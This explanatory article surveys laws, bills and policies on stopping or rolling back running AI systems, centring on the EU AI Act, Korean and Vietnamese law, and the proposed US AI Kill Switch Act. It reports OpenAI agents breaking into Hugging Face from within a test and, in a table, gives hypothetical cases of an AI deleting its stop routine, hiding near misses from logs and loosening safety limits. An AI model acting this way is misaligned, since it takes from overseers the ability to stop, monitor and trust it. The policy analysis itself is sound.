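Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to a running AI system: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law from 2020 and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026. The other four concern a service or its use. For example, a Chinese provider of humanlike chatbots that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records.

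Vietnam's law divides the responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers have to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to do so.

None of the 40 documents specifies who may restart a stopped system, or on what evidence. No law in force covers the servers AI runs on, their chips or their power supply. In their safety policies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding a model under some conditions, but none commits to being able to stop a model that is already running.

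### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as managing workers. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

If the planning software also assigned work to human pickers according to how fast each had been, it would probably be high-risk under the Act. The provider would then have to design it so that the person overseeing it could interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so somebody would still have to work out what the robots should do with their crates when it stops.

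According to the Act's preamble, systems should also have built-in limits that they can't override. This is very close to the rule that learning software must not be able to write to its own update gate. But courts use a preamble only to help interpret a law, and it doesn't bind anyone directly.

As the deployer, the warehouse company would have to suspend the software and inform the provider and the authorities if it had reason to think that using the software as instructed could present a risk. The authorities could then require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. This power is useful when a product has a design fault but far too slow for an emergency, and the Act doesn't let any official press the stop button.

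Two other provisions deal specifically with systems that keep learning after release. The first covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased results become part of the data it learns from. Say the software sends a picker who had a slow week to the furthest aisles. Her times get worse because she has further to walk, so the software learns that she is slow and sends her there again. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain.

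A substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. Under the second provision, a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plans for medical devices and has the same limit, since the provider can describe only the changes it foresees, such as monthly retraining on new delivery times.

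Learning can also change who is responsible, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. If the warehouse company let the software learn beyond what the documentation covered, it might have to guarantee a working stop function for a model that still ran on the developer's servers, even though the developer would be better able to stop it. The developer would owe the company reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that under the Act this access is meant for assessments, not emergencies.

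None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as managing workers, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Machinery Regulation, which requires remote-controlled machines to stop when they lose contact, applies from January 2027. A European warehouse will therefore have a legal duty to stop a robot that loses contact months before the duty to stop the software that assigns work takes effect.

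### Korea, the US military and compulsory forgetting

Korea's 2020 law, unlike EU law, lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user of an AI service to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

But the law doesn't require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister may publish details of how it should work and recommend that companies adopt it. An agency could therefore lawfully request a shutdown that the company has no way to carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no single office has the job of using it. The EU, by contrast, will require a stop button but doesn't authorize any official to press it.

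Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little to fix this. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to stop breaking the law. The law also allows funding for research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work.

The US military has written rules of this kind for itself. The principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in 2020 include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, in the version of January 2023, goes into more detail:

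- Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off.
- A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing.
- A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses contact must not choose new targets by itself.
- If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the military must test it again to make sure that it is still safe and works as intended.

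The last of these is close to an update gate and is stricter than anything in the AI Act, which allows some changes on the basis of a document. But it is only a policy, and the department that has to follow it can change it.

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered something like a compulsory rollback. Everalbum had trained face-recognition software on its users' photographs without proper consent. The FTC made it delete the data and any model it had developed even partly from those photographs. If the warehouse company trained its robots on unlawful recordings of its staff, a similar order could remove every version made since the recordings began. An older version in storage would then be useful. The FTC relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had deleted the models, because it is hard for an outsider to confirm that no copy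 remains.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law gives officials a general power to stop a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

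The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. If the Department of Homeland Security applied the revenue test to each model separately, the law could not cover a model released in June 2026 until 2027, because the model would have earned nothing in 2025. The department could avoid this by defining the technology more broadly, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

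The warehouse company would almost certainly be too small to count. But if it rented its planning model from a company that did count, an order to that company could stop the whole fleet. The warehouse company would then need a simpler way to plan deliveries until the model was available again.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident, of which there are four kinds.

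| Covered incident | What it might look like in planning software |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down | It deletes the stop routine |
| Unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage | It blocks the fire exits during a fire |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | It removes near misses from the log |
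| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal nobody intended | It raises the robots' speed limit without permission |

The definition of loss of control explicitly includes a system that changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation. A learning system that got around its update gate to loosen a safety limit would fit that description, even if nobody was hurt.

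After deciding that an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, but the department would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order need not mean a complete shutdown, because the bill would require the department to consider a graduated set of measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one ability, suspending it, or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version (a rollback). The bill covers only the emergency part of an override, however, and leaves the approval of ordinary updates to the company.

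Anadolu Agency explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no switch of their own. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

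Breaking the bill's general requirements could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million. This would hurt a company that only just met the revenue test of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay for quite a while. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

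### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The bill might not cover the break-in. It counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others.

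The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so red-teaming arguably ends once an agent is breaking into another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could say that the test was still running.

The exclusion sensibly protects testing. If a model is ever going to sabotage its off switch, researchers want that to happen in the laboratory, and a company that risked a shutdown order after every bad result would run fewer tests. Congress could keep that protection and still cover escapes by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test. Without a change like this, the bill would not cover an incident very similar to the one that prompted it.

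Perez has other criticisms of the bill. The department could act only after an incident, even if it could see one coming. Its orders would go to the company that operates the system, not to the cloud providers whose servers it runs on. The orders would have no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting. He proposes letting an agency order infrastructure companies to cut off specified activity when serious harm is imminent, but each order would lapse after a short time unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The stop would therefore expire, instead of the permission to operate. This would protect companies from an official who forgot about them or bore a grudge, but an agency that missed a deadline could let a dangerous system back into service.

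### The case for the bill and against it

Supporters say the bill fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu also wants the federal government to have clear authority and a clear process. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that what OpenAI's agents did would have been a felony if a person had done it.

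Steinhauser's argument is stronger than it may sound. Companies can switch off their own servers, but after the Fable order Anthropic couldn't cut off only the users it had been told to, and OpenAI took four days to connect the July break-in with its own agents. A duty to maintain finer controls might have helped Anthropic, though probably not OpenAI.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The bill's timetable supports him, since a company has 15 days to report an incident and the department then has to consult two other offices. Hugging Face would have had to defend itself in any case. But the duty to build the controls doesn't depend on how fast officials act, because the company could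 use the controls itself.

Thierer also warns that companies may do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety. This does happen with some regulations, but the companies' present policies contain no commitment to stop a running model, so even a low minimum would be an improvement. He adds that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage is unclear, since the bill doesn't restrict what companies may build and the controls would probably cost little compared with training a model.

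He worries most about abuse, because a government that can switch off an information system can also switch off speech it dislikes. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because of such fears and partly because it would have created a single point of failure. The bill's safeguards are weak in the short term, since a company would have to comply before it could object.

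In June, however, the government got two models withdrawn without this bill, through an unpublished order under export controls rather than a law on AI. The bill would at least require a finding that a defined incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and it would allow for review in court. But it wouldn't repeal the export controls, so an administration that disliked those conditions could use them again. Anyone worried about abuse should therefore want limits on both the export controls and the bill's powers.

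*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published by *Lawfare*, objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who uses the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it is vaguer about the other two. "Shut down such technology" could mean one model or every product that uses it, and the pursuit of an unintended goal could be a catastrophe or an ordinary bug. For example, the robots that learned to squeeze past people were pursuing speed in a way nobody intended, but few people would want a cabinet secretary to handle that problem.

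### Where the bill stands

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce intervene earlier, without waiting for an incident. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would have to judge a danger that had not yet happened, probably with much of the evidence in the company's hands. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

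At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu said that Congress could pass it before the session ended on 3 January, which would be unusually fast. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September.

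The bill's prospects may be better in the new year. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and elected Lieu to the fourth-highest post in their House leadership. Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
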